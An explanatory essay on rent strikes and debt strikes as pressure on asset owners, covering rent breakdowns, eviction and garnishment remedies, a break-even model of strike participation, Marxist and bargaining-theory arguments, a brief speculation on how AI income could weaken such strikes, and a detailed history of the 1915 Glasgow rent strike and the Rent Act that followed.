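# Rent strikes and debt strikes as coercion of asset owners, and what advanced AI would do to them

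## What are rent strikes and debt strikes?

In a rent strike, a group of tenants jointly refuse to pay some or all of their rent until their demands are met. In a debt strike, a group of borrowers jointly and publicly refuse to repay, to win cancellation or better terms. Both put pressure on asset owners, meaning the people, firms and state bodies that receive income from owning land, buildings, loans, shares or machines. Tenants have used rent strikes for more than a century, and in 1915 strikers in Glasgow won a national law on rents. Borrowers have tried debt strikes against both banks and government lenders.

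*Rent Strikes and Tenant Power*, Gowing's study of American law on rent strikes, describes them as a last resort after negotiation has failed, because everyone who joins risks losing their home. *Debt strike*, an entry in Beautiful Trouble's collection of protest tactics, describes a debt strike as a coordinated refusal to make monthly payments that forces the banks to negotiate. Strikers hope for that result, but a refusal to pay can be a strike without achieving it.

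### Refusal, inability and the neighbouring tactics

Most people who miss payments are not on strike. About 9.5 million Americans, one in five federal student loan borrowers, were in default in July 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Wave of student loan borrowers default after pandemic-era protections lapse* (2026). They owe about $234 billion, according to *Trump admin plans to hire student loan debt collectors* (Blake, 2026). These defaults are not a debt strike, because the borrowers did not coordinate and have made no demand that the government could meet to end them.

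In *Can't Pay Won't Pay* (2021), the Debt Collective, an American organisation of debtors, notes that more than a million student borrowers default each year, each of them alone, and proposes that they collectively refuse to pay instead. Organisers describe this as a change from "can't pay" to "won't pay", Nonprofit Quarterly reports. In practice, some strikers could not have paid in full anyway, while others have the money in the bank. The difference matters when the strike ends, because only people who kept the money can pay the arrears as part of a settlement.

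The name comes from the labour strike, and Gowing takes the parallel seriously, since tenants withhold rent as workers withhold labour, and both deprive the other side of something it values. But a striking worker usually loses wages from the first day and owes the employer nothing for the hours not worked, while a striking tenant keeps the cash and goes on living in the flat as the unpaid rent builds up as debt. American labour law also gives strikers some protection against dismissal (though employers may still hire permanent replacements) and obliges employers to bargain with a recognised union. Gowing found that no American jurisdiction obliges landlords to bargain with tenants.

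A consumer boycott is an agreed refusal to buy a product. It breaks no existing obligation to pay, so a coffee company has nothing to sue for when people stop buying its coffee. Tenants and borrowers have already signed contracts to pay, so they can be sued if they strike. But they are also withholding money that the owner was due and may have promised to somebody else.

### Where a month's rent goes

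Often the somebody else is a bank. Cuffy, in *Where Does a Dollar of Rent Go?*, broke down the average rent dollar using 2024 accounts from more than 16,000 American apartment properties. For a tenant who pays $1,500 a month, a round figure chosen for illustration, her averages work out like this:

| Where the money goes | Cents per dollar | Out of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage on the building | 44 | $660 |
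| Insurance, utilities, maintenance and other running costs | 27 | $405 |
| Property tax | 10 | $150 |
| On-site staff | 7 | $105 |
| Reserve for major repairs | 1 | $15 |
| Owner's profit | 11 | $165 |

So the landlord in this example passes on $1,335 and keeps $165. Few of the landlord's expenses shrink when the rent stops. The landlord still owes property tax to the city and debt service, the interest and principal due each period, to the lender. Many apartment mortgages end up in pools whose investors receive the payments. Some of the owners' profit goes to public pension funds and workers' retirement accounts, as the National Apartment Association's *Breaking Down One Dollar of Rent* points out.

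Cuffy works for the National Apartment Association, the landlords' trade body, which publishes these figures to show that margins are thin. According to the association's *Dollar of Rent Tool*, the data come from loan records and lenders' appraisals, so the sample leans heavily towards buildings with a mortgage. The association calls the values illustrative and does not offer them as representative of all rental housing. It works out the mortgage share from a ratio that lenders use, typically requiring a building to earn 1.25 times its debt payment after running costs. Cuffy's averages match that ratio exactly, since the lender's 44 cents and the owner's 11 add up to 55, which is 1.25 times 44. The split between lender and owner may therefore reflect a lending standard as much as what owners really keep. Where an owner is paying down the loan, part of the 44 cents also increases the owner's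 stake in the building.

Many landlords have no lender to pay. Only a little over a third of U.S. rental units in properties with one to four units carried a mortgage or similar debt in 2021, according to Multifamily Executive's *HUD, Census Release 2021 Rental Housing Finance Survey Findings*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Rental Housing Finance Survey* counted 49.7 million rental units, of which nearly a third were single homes and 39% were in properties with 50 or more units. If the owner in the example had paid off the building and her other costs stayed the same, she would keep $825 of the $1,500. She would lose more income in a strike than her indebted neighbour earns in profit, but she would have no mortgage payment to make.

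### Where a loan payment goes

A homeowner's mortgage payment, part interest and part principal, goes first to a servicer, the company that keeps the accounts. The servicer takes a fee and sends the rest to whoever owns the loan, which may be the bank that made it or investors who hold shares in a pool of mortgages. The house makes the loan relatively safe for them. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can force a sale and take what it is owed from the proceeds, so its loss is limited to any shortfall plus the delay and the legal costs.

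Hospital bills have no comparable backing. *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital usually pursues the patient itself for 8 to 24 months, and that many hospitals then sell the unpaid debt in bulk to a collector at a steep discount. From 2018 to 2020, a charity working with the researchers to buy and cancel such debts paid 5.5 cents per dollar for bills about a year old. It paid less than one cent per dollar for bills that had been with collectors for several years.

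The patients in the first group had an average of $1,321 in debt cancelled, which cost about $73 per patient at that price. A collector who bought on the same terms and recovered the full amount from one patient would take in eighteen times what they paid for that patient's debt. Collectors do ask for the full amount, as New England Public Media (2023) reported, but they usually don't get it, which is why the debt is so cheap. A strike by these patients would mostly withhold money that the collector never expected to receive.

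The US government is the lender on a federal student loan. The borrower pays a servicer, which passes the money to the government, and the government can fall back on taxes and its own borrowing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government suspended payments and most collection activity, which a landlord with a mortgage could not have chosen to do for long.

### What the owner can do about nonpayment

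The mildest remedy is a late fee, which the lease or loan contract sets for missing the due date. It brings in no cash while the strikers refuse to pay, but it makes settling more expensive for them. Collection costs on defaulted student loans have the same effect but are larger.

A landlord's serious remedy is eviction, which in most of the United States has to go through a court. Gowing explains that a landlord generally may not change the locks, remove a tenant's belongings or cut off the water, even when the tenant has plainly broken the lease. But the court process is fast, with hearings typically held within days of the notice. About 90% of landlords have a lawyer at the hearing, compared with 10% of tenants. If a whole building is on rent strike, the landlord has to bring a separate case against each household.

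Some rent withholding is lawful. Since the 1970s, courts in many places have treated the duty to pay rent as dependent on the landlord keeping the home fit to live in, and some jurisdictions let tenants stop paying when the landlord fails to do so. Tenants usually have to put the rent into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the landlord makes the repairs. This protection does not cover a strike for lower rents, or one in sympathy with neighbours whose flats are worse. Escrow also takes some of the pressure off the landlord. Gowing argues that a wealthy landlord who knows the money is safe has little reason to hurry over one tenant's repairs.

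Foreclosure, the mortgage lender's equivalent of eviction, is when the lender takes or sells the property to recover the loan. Only some American states require a court case for this. If a rent strike leaves a landlord unable to pay the mortgage, the bank may foreclose on the building, and the strikers then have to deal with a new owner who has made them no promises.

An unsecured creditor has no collateral to seize, so it must go after the debtor's income. According to Saving for College, a private student lender has to sue, win a judgment, and then ask the court for a garnishment order, which makes the employer send part of the debtor's wages to the lender. A medical debt collector generally has to sue too. Legal action costs money and may not be worth it for a debt bought at a cent on the dollar.

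The federal government can collect on defaulted student loans without suing the borrower. According to Federal Student Aid's *Student Loan Default and Collections*, a loan enters default after 270 days without the scheduled payments. After 360 days, the government can order an employer to hand over up to 15% of the borrower's disposable pay, and it can withhold tax refunds and some benefits, including Social Security. Borrowers get written notice and may ask for a hearing, but no judge has to approve the order. By law, borrowers must be left with at least 30 times the federal hourly minimum wage each week, according to Fortune (2026), which comes to $217.50 at $7.25 an hour. A borrower with $800 a week in disposable pay could therefore lose $120, while one with $240 could lose only $22.50.

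At the end of 2026 the government was barely using these powers. In January the U.S. Department of Education delayed wage garnishment and the seizure of tax refunds while it reorganised repayment. In March it agreed to hand defaulted loans over to the Treasury, whose collection programme can hire private contractors. News From The States' *Collections are coming for millions of student loans in default* (2026) reported in November that garnishment could return as soon as 2027. A debt strike during the pause would have faced a government that could garnish most strikers' wages but had chosen, for the moment, not to.

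Defaults still damaged credit records during the pause, as the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking warned in *ED Temporarily Pauses Wage Garnishment and Tax Refund Seizures for Defaulted Borrowers* (2026). A default can stay on the record for years and make the next loan more expensive or the next flat harder to get. When Kluender and colleagues cancelled old medical debts that would otherwise have appeared on credit reports, scores rose by only 3.4 points on average, but by 13.8 points among people with no other debts in collection. That suggests the threat of a damaged record is weaker against people whose records are already bad. The threat is also weakening for medical bills. About 15 million Americans still have them on their reports, according to Wu (2026), in *Digital Library*, but several states restrict reporting them and the credit bureaus have voluntarily dropped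 some. A federal court in Texas, however, struck down a nationwide ban.

### When the owner does not need the money

The rent a tenant pays is different from what economists call economic rent, which is income above what it takes to bring a resource into use. The return to bare land is economic rent because the land would be there even if no one earned anything from it. A tenant's $1,500 payment may include some economic rent for the location, but it also pays for the building, the boiler and the insurance.

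Rent strikes and debt strikes work on owners who need the money, and owners already differ a good deal in how long they can go without it. A landlord who owes the bank $660 a month on every flat needs the rent badly, while one with no mortgage needs it less. A collector who bought medical debt at a cent on the dollar doesn't rely on any one patient's payment, and the US government went for years without collecting on most of its student loans.

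Advanced AI could push many more of them towards the comfortable end. Suppose the wealthy came to live mainly on AI income, meaning the income that AI systems generate for their owners and for the owners of the chips, power and machines they run on. Rent and loan payments from ordinary households might then be a small part of their income, or a part they could give up without noticing. They would still own the buildings and the loans, and the courts would still evict and garnish on their behalf. It is unclear what tenants and borrowers could then win by refusing to pay them.

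## Why does refusing together give payers power over owners?

A landlord who stops receiving one tenant's rent can pay the bills out of the others' rent and take that tenant to court. If forty tenants stop paying in the same month, the bills may come due long before the court can evict all the strikers. The outcome of a rent strike therefore depends partly on whether the landlord runs out of money before the court can evict them.

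### The landlord's shortfall

Suppose a building has n flats, each let for a monthly rent of R, and a share s of the tenants are on strike. The landlord pays running costs of O and debt service of D. Each month:

cash flow = (1 − s)nR − O − D

A hypothetical building has 100 flats renting for $1,500 a month, with monthly running costs of $60,000 and debt service of $72,000. When everyone pays, the landlord collects $150,000 and has $18,000 left over. Each striker withholds $1,500, so cash flow after costs and debt service falls to zero when 12% of tenants strike. That share is the building's break-even participation. If 40% strike, the landlord collects $90,000, owes $132,000 and is $42,000 short each month.

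In general, break-even participation is 1 − (O + D)/nR, the landlord's profit margin. The invented building just meets lenders' usual 1.25 ratio, and Cuffy's average building would break even at 11%. Some tenants miss rent even in a normal month. Friedrich Engels noted in *The Housing Question* (1872) that rents have to cover bad debts and empty periods as well as repairs. If five of the 100 flats are already empty or in arrears, seven strikers are enough.

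A landlord who has paid off the mortgage can withstand a much bigger strike:

| Tenants on strike | Rent collected | Cash flow with the mortgage | Cash flow without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% | $132,000 | $0 | $72,000 |
| 40% | $90,000 | −$42,000 | $30,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | −$72,000 | $0 |

A 40% strike costs both landlords $60,000 a month, but only the one with a mortgage has to find money from somewhere else.

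### The tenant's risk

Zane (2026) explains in *Law, Political Economy, and Organizing for Tenant Power* that a landlord must bring a separate case against each household, which strikers hope will make the landlord give up. Gowing adds that bargaining can cost the landlord less than going to court. If each case cost a hypothetical $3,000, a landlord with 100 flats would spend $120,000 to evict 40 households, as much as cutting the rent on every flat by $100 a month for a year.

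If the courts can evict only K striking households a month, each household's risk of eviction that month is roughly K divided by the number of households on strike. If K is four, a tenant who strikes alone will probably lose the flat, but a tenant who strikes with 39 others has a one in ten chance of losing it that month.

The risk builds up over time, though. Suppose the court removes four households every month and the landlord immediately re-lets each flat for the same rent. After seven months, only twelve strikers are left and the landlord is breaking even again. The landlord needs $168,000 in savings to last that long, before legal fees. If the tenants' lawyers slow the court to two evictions a month, the landlord needs $315,000. If automated filing doubled the original pace to eight a month, $96,000 would be enough.

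Tenants and homeowners in Boston slowed the city's eviction court in this way after the 2008 financial crisis. Members of the tenant union City Life/Vida Urbana fought eviction after foreclosure by raising every defence they could, which created a bottleneck in the court and ran up costs for the opposing law firms, according to *Tenant Union Law* (Baltz, 2024), a survey of ten American campaigns.

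The first tenant to stop paying is at risk because the court can use its full capacity on that one case. The tenant would be much safer if 39 neighbours joined in, but can't be sure that they will. The landlord can also choose whom to take to court first, and the organisers are an obvious choice. A slow court limits evictions but not filings, so the landlord may still file against all 40 households in the first week. Baltz notes that landlords and data companies can build blacklists from eviction filings, so even tenants who keep their flats may struggle to rent another. Guzmán and Ill-Raga trace tenant blacklists to landlords' associations in cities such as Stockholm and Berlin in the late nineteenth century. At least 29 American states protect tenants from retaliation for organising, but none extends that protection to a rent strike.

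Pledges mean that no tenant has to strike first. Each promises to strike once an agreed number, say 40, have signed, and they all start together. According to *What is the rent strike?* (Long, 2026), the new Tenant Union Federation in the United States has borrowed card-signing drives and the goal of a supermajority from labour unions.

A strike fund spreads the losses. If losing a flat costs a household $6,000 and four of the 40 households lose theirs in a month, $600 from each striker would cover their losses. Each striker is withholding $1,500, but may eventually have to pay some or all of it to the landlord.

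Strikers have reason to put their rent in escrow, even though this reassures the landlord that the money is there. In Missouri, according to Baltz, a judge can make tenants post all their back rent as a bond before considering their complaints about the building, so strikers who have spent the money may never get their complaints heard. Gowing thinks judges may listen more readily to tenants when they know where the rent is going, but would let the strikers decide whether to use escrow. Tenants who strike because they can't afford a rent increase can't put the increase in escrow either.

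Lawyers can give strikers more time, and so can the rules in some places. Where tenants have a right to clear their arrears after receiving notice, some have stopped paying rent and resumed just before judgment, forcing the court to dismiss the case.

Some strikes succeed without much legal protection. In 2016 a landlord in Boyle Heights, Los Angeles, told some tenants, several of them mariachi musicians, that their rent would rise by 80%. Neighbours whose rent had not changed joined the strike because they expected to be next. The tenants withheld rent for months, picketed the landlord's house and took their story to the press. Gowing reports that the landlord settled almost a year after the first rent notice, for a 14% increase, 42-month leases and a 5% cap on later annual increases. The tenants repaid only part of the withheld rent.

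### What the landlord can fall back on

Many landlords have some recourse against a rent strike, although Long writes that they have none because tenants are the only source of their profits. The hypothetical landlord could outlast the strike with $168,000, which is a little over nine months' profit from the building, and a cautious owner might well have saved that much.

Owning other properties helps an owner withstand a strike even more. Suppose an owner of ten identical buildings normally makes a profit of $180,000 a month. If every tenant in one building went on strike, the owner would lose $150,000 and still make $30,000. To wipe out the profit, organisers would need 120 strikers among the 1,000 households in all ten buildings, probably including some in buildings the organisers have never visited.

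A rent strike can benefit a landlord who can easily find new tenants. Baltz observes that rent strikes don't always work on landlords who would rather evict than collect. Nonpayment gives the landlord legal grounds to evict, and if a flat rented at $1,500 a month would fetch $2,000 from someone new, the extra rent makes up for four months of lost rent within a year of re-letting.

A patient lender also helps the landlord. If the bank agrees to defer the $72,000 monthly mortgage payment, the landlord facing a 40% strike has $30,000 a month left after running costs instead of a $42,000 shortfall. The deferred payments will still come due later.

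Long acknowledges that landlords can pay late, refinance or sell, but says these options all depend on the building's expected rent. The invented building earns $1.08 million a year after running costs, so a buyer who wants a 6% return would pay $18 million for it. If buyers expect the strike to end with every rent $100 lower, the price falls to $16 million. A new lender applying the 1.25 ratio would then allow debt service of only $64,000 a month, less than the landlord already owes.

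But that rent could come from new tenants. A buyer who expects to clear the building and charge $2,000 a flat might hardly lower the price they offer for it.

### More like a labour strike or a boycott?

Long, a tenant organiser, uses Marx's economics to argue that a rent strike resembles a labour strike more than a consumer boycott. In Marx's theory, a good's value comes from the labour time needed to produce it, and profit comes from the value that workers produce beyond what they are paid. In Long's example, a fast-food worker produces $400 of value in a day and is paid the $100 they need to live on. The company keeps the other $300, and a labour strike cuts off that money by stopping production. A merchant's profit is part of the value that workers have already created elsewhere. If customers boycott a car dealer, the dealer still has the cars and can wait or sell them to another dealer.

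Long then extends the theory to housing. Landlords control scarce land that people need to live on, which lets them charge what Marx called monopoly rent. This is similar to what other economists call scarcity rent, the economic rent earned by something whose supply cannot readily grow. When monopoly rent rises, tenants must spend more of the working day earning the money to pay it. On this view, tenants pay rent out of value they produced at work, so a rent strike also cuts off profit at its source.

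Engels had rejected the comparison more than a century earlier, in reply to a German follower of the French socialist Proudhon. The follower had written that tenants stand in the same relation to house owners as wage workers do to capitalists. Engels called renting a "simple commodity sale". The tenant buys the use of a home with what he has earned, or will earn, by selling his labour. Even when the landlord overcharges, rent only moves existing value from tenant to landlord, whereas an employer gets new value out of the worker.

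Long accepts that tenants do not produce surplus value as tenants, so Long's argument depends on tracing the rent back to the tenant's job. But a worker's grocery money comes from the same job. Long can answer that groceries contain other people's labour while bare land contains none. That is a real difference within Marx's theory, but it doesn't show that a landlord is easier to hurt than a grocer. Pensioners' rent doesn't come from current work, and withholding it would hurt a landlord just as much.

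Mainstream bargaining theory supports much of Long's conclusion without a labour theory of value. It explains each side's power by what that side would lose in a longer dispute and what it could get elsewhere. A landlord can't let last month's housing to someone else, whereas a car dealer can sell this month's cars next month. An airline can't sell last week's empty seats either, but during a boycott it can offer the boycotters' seats to other passengers. Rent strikers stay in their flats, so the landlord can't let them to anyone else, much as an employer can't bring in replacements when strikers occupy the factory.

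Bargaining theory also explains why some demands are harder to win. Suppose the landlord expects a 40% strike to last four more months, hopes to recover half the arrears and would spend $30,000 on lawyers. Holding out would cost $150,000. Cutting all 100 rents by $100 for one year would cost $120,000, so agreeing is cheaper. A permanent cut would reduce the building's value by $2 million, so the landlord should fight it unless the cash runs out first. Long's comparison is a good one, but the source of the landlord's profit matters less than how long the landlord can wait and who controls the flats in the meantime.

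### Why debt strikes are harder

Tenants in one building can knock on each other's doors, but one lender's borrowers may live all over the country, and often only the lender and its servicer know who they all are. City Life/Vida Urbana could find Boston homeowners facing foreclosure because the law required public notice, which gave the group their addresses. There is no comparable list of student borrowers or hospital patients.

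Borrowers who organise against a hospital may also find that it has sold their bills to a collector. Suppose the collector pays $55,000 for $1 million of medical debt and expects to recover $110,000. Leaving aside the cost of collecting, it would lose money on the purchase only if a strike stopped more than half of the expected payments.

Most borrowers, unlike tenants, have no property to occupy during a strike. A lender can't take back a degree or an operation and rent it to someone else. Mortgage borrowers are an exception, since they can stay in the house and fight the foreclosure. Unsecured borrowers lack that option, but they don't risk eviction by the lender they are striking against. If enough of them refuse to pay, they can also protect themselves from a private lender by overloading the courts with its lawsuits. This protects them much less from the US government, which can garnish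 wages without suing.

### When the owner does not need the money

Some landlords would keep most of their income even if every tenant went on strike. At the Ellis Lakeview Apartments in Chicago, Baltz explains, the federal government paid 70% of the rent directly to the landlord. Tenants who withheld their 30% would have risked their subsidised homes while the landlord kept receiving the other 70%. Instead of withholding rent, they campaigned for the government to stop paying the landlord. In the invented building, the same split would raise break-even participation from 12% to 40%.

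A rent strike can put both financial and political pressure on an owner. Financial pressure comes from the income the owner loses, while political pressure comes from getting officials, lenders or the public to act against the owner. Political pressure may still work on an owner who gets little of their total income from ordinary households' rent and loan payments.

Losing rent did not end the landlord's neglect of Brith Sholom House, a Philadelphia block for elderly and disabled people. Zane recounts that tenants began organising to withhold rent in 2019, and that the city revoked the landlord's licence to collect it. In 2023 the city's housing authority also stopped its subsidies, and the building went into foreclosure. The tenants held rallies, spoke at council hearings and showed politicians around. In 2024 the housing authority agreed to buy the building for $24 million, repair it and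 keep it affordable. The landlord received nothing from the sale. Zane, who draws on experience in Philadelphia's tenant movement, credits the organising for the rescue, though an impending gas shut-off and a forced sale also gave officials reasons to act.

Strikers sometimes target an organisation that collects no rent from them. In October 2024 the union KC Tenants organised a strike in two Kansas City buildings with mortgages backed by Fannie Mae, a mortgage company under government control. Besides making demands of their landlords, the tenants wanted Fannie Mae's regulator to require an annual rent cap on every building with a mortgage under its supervision. Those buildings housed 16 million tenants. The rent from two buildings was far too little to pressure the regulator financially, so the strike could influence it only by drawing attention and support.

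Political pressure works only if somebody in power is willing to respond. Eviction blockades, in which supporters physically stop officers from removing a household, are an extreme form of this pressure. Baltz points out that they take a lot of labour, expose people to arrest and rely heavily on public sympathy. They are hard to repeat at hundreds of addresses.

### Withholding rent as resistance to domination

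Sentinel Real Estate, which owned one of the Kansas City buildings, said the strikers had failed to meet their lease obligations. Karp, in *Rent Strikes as a Righteous Form of Resistance*, replies that this misdescribes the relationship. Landlords dominate tenants, in Karp's sense, because they can set the terms on which tenants live without giving them a say. They can raise the rent, neglect repairs, watch who comes and goes, and threaten eviction. A strike is therefore a political act against unaccountable power as well as an economic tactic. Guzmán and Ill-Raga similarly argue that a lease, like an employment contract, presents the two sides as free and equal and so hides the power one has over the other.

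Karp argues that tenants who dislike their landlord can't easily escape by moving, because moving is expensive and disruptive, and most people who leave one landlord have to rent from another. A larger supply of housing would make leaving easier but would not give tenants a say in how their homes are run. Lower rents wouldn't either, and could increase a landlord's control, because tenants with an unusually cheap flat have more to lose. Karp wants legal protection for tenant unions and a right to bargain and strike, modelled on American labour law. *Private Government at Home* (2025) develops Karp's theory of domination at greater length.

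This argument seems stronger against a company with thousands of flats than against someone letting out a spare room, who may have little more power than the lodger. The argument also doesn't depend on the landlord's finances, so it would justify a strike against an owner who could easily do without the rent. Such an owner could still ignore the strikers, unless they used the argument to persuade officials or the public to step in.

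## How did the Glasgow rent strike of 1915 win a national law?

Rent strikers in Glasgow withheld very little money in 1915, yet Parliament froze rents nationwide five weeks after a landlord's agent took 18 of them to court. Britain was at war, and the city's shipyards and engineering works supplied the navy and the army. Many of the strikers worked in them or were married to men who did.

### The shortage and the rent increases

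McQueen (2017), in *The Glasgow Rent Strikes, 1915*, traces the city's shortage of working-class housing to 1911, when builders began to fall behind demand. The war brought more workers to the city and drew money and labour away from building. Private landlords let 90% of Britain's homes in 1915, compared with 19% now (Robson, 2025), so most households could face a rent increase.

Early in 1915 Glasgow's house owners' association proposed rent increases of 5 to 10%. In March a councillor said landlords had added £100,000, or about 5%, to rents in a month. Increases reached 25% in some districts, according to *Rent Unrest* (Gray, 2018). George Barnes, a Glasgow MP, told the Commons that a landlord in the poor east end had raised the rent on each home in a block of 42 from £13 16s. to £14 19s. a year, an increase of about 8%. The notices were dated 27 July and gave tenants until 30 July to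 say they were leaving, according to Hansard (1915), the official record of Parliament.

Some landlords were passing on higher costs. According to Hansard, one MP complained in July that Glasgow's main law agents were raising mortgage interest from 4% to 4.5%, and another said that lenders were calling in loans because of the high interest on the government's new War Loan. The extra half point raised a landlord's interest bill by an eighth. If interest took 40% of the rent, a 5% rent increase would cover the extra interest. The higher rate would not justify a 25% increase, and many of the rent increases had come months earlier.

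### Paying the old rent and stopping evictions

The strike began in Govan, a shipbuilding district, after landlords raised rents on 264 tenement homes in April and May. Eventually 260 of the tenants refused to pay. Mary Barbour, a Govan housewife, set up the local branch of the Glasgow Women's Housing Association and held meetings in kitchens and closes (the shared entrances to tenements), according to Glasgow City Council's *Mary Barbour*. Other leaders included Agnes Dollan and Helen Crawfurd, a former suffragette. McQueen argues that Barbour's admirers have overlooked the role of the Independent Labour Party, whose councillors connected the women with trade unions and other tenants' groups.

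Most strikers seem to have withheld only the increase. Women posted the pre-war rent to the factor, the agent who managed the homes for their owner. When one factor sent an employee to return the money, the women pelted him with flour and pea meal and chased him down the street. If all 42 households in Barnes's block had paid the old rent, their landlord would have lost £48 a year and still collected about £580. A landlord who made a profit in 1914 would have run out of money only if costs had risen a lot.

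The courts could still order the strikers out. The sheriff's officers who enforced those orders usually came while the men were at work, so the women organised the defence. One sat with a bell in the close, the tenement's shared entrance, while her neighbours did their housework. When the officers arrived, she rang it and the others came running with flour bombs.

In Shettleston, a landlord's agent sued the family of Michael McHugh over less than £1 of unpaid rent while McHugh, a miner, lay wounded in a French hospital. The miners' union offered to pay, but the local judge gave Mrs McHugh and her children 48 hours to leave. Five hundred women volunteered to guard the house, and the police advised the court officers not to enforce the order. In October about 2,000 people surrounded the Partick home of Andrew Hood, a strike leader, and kept the officers away. Tenement families lived close enough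 to hear each other's bells, which made such blockades easier to repeat.

Forward, the Independent Labour Party's newspaper, put the number on strike at 5,000 at the start of October, 10,000 by the end of the month and 25,000 by mid-November. It supported the strike, so it had reason to round up. Gray cites different historians for figures of 20,000 and 25,000. A centenary motion published by UK Parliament (2015) claims 30,000 households, which is more than even Forward claimed.

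### 17 November 1915

In September the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said only that he was having the matter watched. According to Hansard, David Lloyd George, the minister of munitions, told MPs on 13 October that rent increases were aggravating labour unrest and that the government would ask Parliament for new powers if it needed them. A few days later the Secretary for Scotland appointed a judge and an economist to investigate.

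Meanwhile Daniel Nicholson, a factor in Partick, took 18 tenants to the small debts court, where the sheriff might treat the unpaid rent as a debt and have it deducted from their wages. That would let Nicholson collect the rent without sending officers into the closes, where crowds of women with bells could keep them out. Gray calls all 18 munitions workers, but McQueen, using the local press, counts 15 who worked in shipyards or munitions.

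On 16 November Lloyd George asked Nicholson's solicitor to drop or postpone the cases while Parliament passed a law. Nicholson refused. The next day a crowd marched to the court, including shipyard and engineering workers who had stopped work for the day. Gray puts the crowd at 10,000 to 15,000, and Glasgow City Council puts it at 20,000. It is uncertain exactly which yards stopped. Foster (1990), in *Strike Action and Working-Class Politics on Clydeside 1914-1919*, records a major one-day stoppage but accepts the historian Iain McLean's finding that Willie Gallacher, a leading shop steward, later named the wrong workplaces.

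The sheriff agreed to see a deputation of workers. According to Vanguard's *Workers’ Deputation to the Sheriff* (1915), a report in a socialist newspaper, a man from the Dalmuir shipyard told him that its 8,000 workers had stayed at work under protest and would stop if he ruled against the tenants. The man said the country could do without factors but not without those workers. Another speaker complained that the law kept munitions workers from leaving for better jobs while factors could still raise their rents. The sheriff offered only a postponement. When a worker suggested that a ruling for the tenants would push the government to act, the sheriff replied that the government would respond instead to "that horrible thought of industrial strife".

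Nicholson's side then dropped the cases, and the next day the government promised a bill. In a popular version, which Glasgow City Council repeats, the court telephoned Lloyd George and he ordered the tenants' release. The court may have called him, but Nicholson was suing the tenants, who were not in custody. McQueen's newspaper sources date Lloyd George's intervention to the day before.

### What the Act did for tenants and landlords

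Hansard's *House of Commons* (1915) shows that Walter Long, the minister in charge of local government, introduced the bill on 25 November. It became law on 23 December, the date Hansard gives for its last stage in the Commons. Gray gives the dates as 28 November and 25 December, but those were a Sunday and Christmas Day.

The Increase of Rent and Mortgage Interest (War Restrictions) Act 1915 set each home's "standard rent" at what the tenant was paying on 3 August 1914, the day before Britain entered the war. From 25 November 1915 a landlord could not recover anything above that in court, even if the tenant had agreed to pay it. According to the text in Hansard, courts also could not evict tenants who paid the permitted rent and kept to their other terms, except for damage, nuisance, the landlord's own need for the home, or any other ground that satisfied the court. Landlords could pass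 on increases in local property taxes and add 6% of what they spent on improvements to the yearly rent. The Act covered homes with a rent or taxable value of up to £35 a year in London, £30 in Scotland and £26 elsewhere.

Nobody policed the Act. Walter Long told MPs in 1916 that it authorised no prosecutions and that he received no reports on it (Hansard, 1916). A tenant whose landlord demanded more than the standard rent had to know what that rent was, pay it and refuse the rest. The Glasgow strikers had been doing much the same at the risk of eviction. The Act did not cancel the increases they had withheld before 25 November, so landlords could in principle still sue for them.

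The Act gave landlords similar protection from their own lenders, so part of the cost of the tenants' victory fell on those lenders. It froze the interest on most of the landlords' mortgages, and lenders could not call in the loan or foreclose as long as the landlord kept the building in repair and was no more than 21 days late with the interest. On a £1,000 mortgage at 4%, the landlord still paid £40 a year, instead of the £45 due if the rate had risen to 4.5%. Frederick Banbury, a Conservative MP, objected that the government was itself paying 5%, so the lender could have earned £50 elsewhere.

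### Rent control and council housing after the war

Ministers meant the freeze to end a few months after the war. But by the Armistice, the cost of building, maintaining and managing property had risen by an estimated 180%, according to Russell's *Rent Strikes*, and landlords would have wanted far more than the 1914 rent. In 1919 Parliament prolonged the Act but gave landlords a limited power to raise rents. The 1920 Act that replaced it was due to run until June 1923, according to *How the New Rent Act Affects You* (1920).

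From 1920 to 1927, tenants in Clydebank, a few miles down the Clyde from Glasgow, fought rent increases with court cases and direct action. The historian Seán Damer, whom Gray quotes, thinks rent control would have ended by the mid-1920s without their resistance. Parliament did not repeal most of it until 1988.

Damer also argues that without the 1915 strike there would have been no Housing and Town Planning Act 1919, which gave councils state money to build homes for rent. In his account, the strike led to the rent freeze, which made building homes to let unprofitable for private builders and left the job to the state.

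But the 1915 Act did not cap the first rent on a new house. If a landlord first let a home after 3 August 1914, its standard rent was whatever the first tenant agreed to pay. Builders may still have feared a stricter law later, or competition from cheap older homes. Even without a freeze, though, high costs and interest rates would have kept many of them from building, and Glasgow had been short of housing since before the war.

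The state had also started paying for houses before the freeze. In October 1915 Christopher Addison, a junior munitions minister, told MPs that his ministry was helping councils to build for munitions workers, with 600 permanent houses planned in Coventry. The 1919 Act later became known as the Addison Act. By 1919 the government faced bigger strikes. Foster finds that the west of Scotland lost 1.25 million working days in January of that year alone. The rent strike probably helped make housing a national issue, but that is much less than Damer claims for it.

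### Why the government gave way

Lost rent explains little of the strike's success. According to Hansard, Barnes gave MPs figures for two Glasgow rent increases, which were £1 3s. and £2 a year. If 25,000 households each withheld £2, landlords would lose £50,000 a year, or 2.5% of the total rents of about £2 million that the councillor's figures from March imply. Forward claimed that 20,000 men in four shipyards were ready to strike. At an assumed wage of £2 a week, they would have stopped £40,000 worth of work in one week.

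Landlords had their own reason to accept a rent freeze, because the Act also limited their lenders to pre-war interest. Edward Evans, whose London owners' association represented £100 million of property, had said publicly that landlords should accept pre-war rents and lenders should accept pre-war interest. The Commons passed the Act without a vote on any clause.

The law was national because discontent extended beyond Glasgow. Walter Long's first draft covered only London, large towns and places where the war had caused a shortage. According to Hansard, Lord Lansdowne told the House of Lords that ministers then found that complaints were general and that they could not draw a sensible line around the worst areas. Ministers also had to consider the army, as Barnes warned that landlords' treatment of soldiers' families was putting men off enlisting.

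Employers stood to gain from cheap housing, because workers with lower rents have less reason to ask for a pay rise. Lansdowne made this argument for the bill. His use of it shows that ministers were thinking about wages, but not that shipbuilders asked for the law.

There is stronger evidence that the government acted to protect munitions output. Lloyd George and Addison had both linked rents to labour unrest before the court case, and Lansdowne hoped that workers protected from rent increases would hesitate before restricting output. Gray notes that tenants in Birmingham, Leeds, Liverpool and other English cities had also gone on strike or protested over rents between 1912 and 1914, but they could not threaten a war effort and won no national law.

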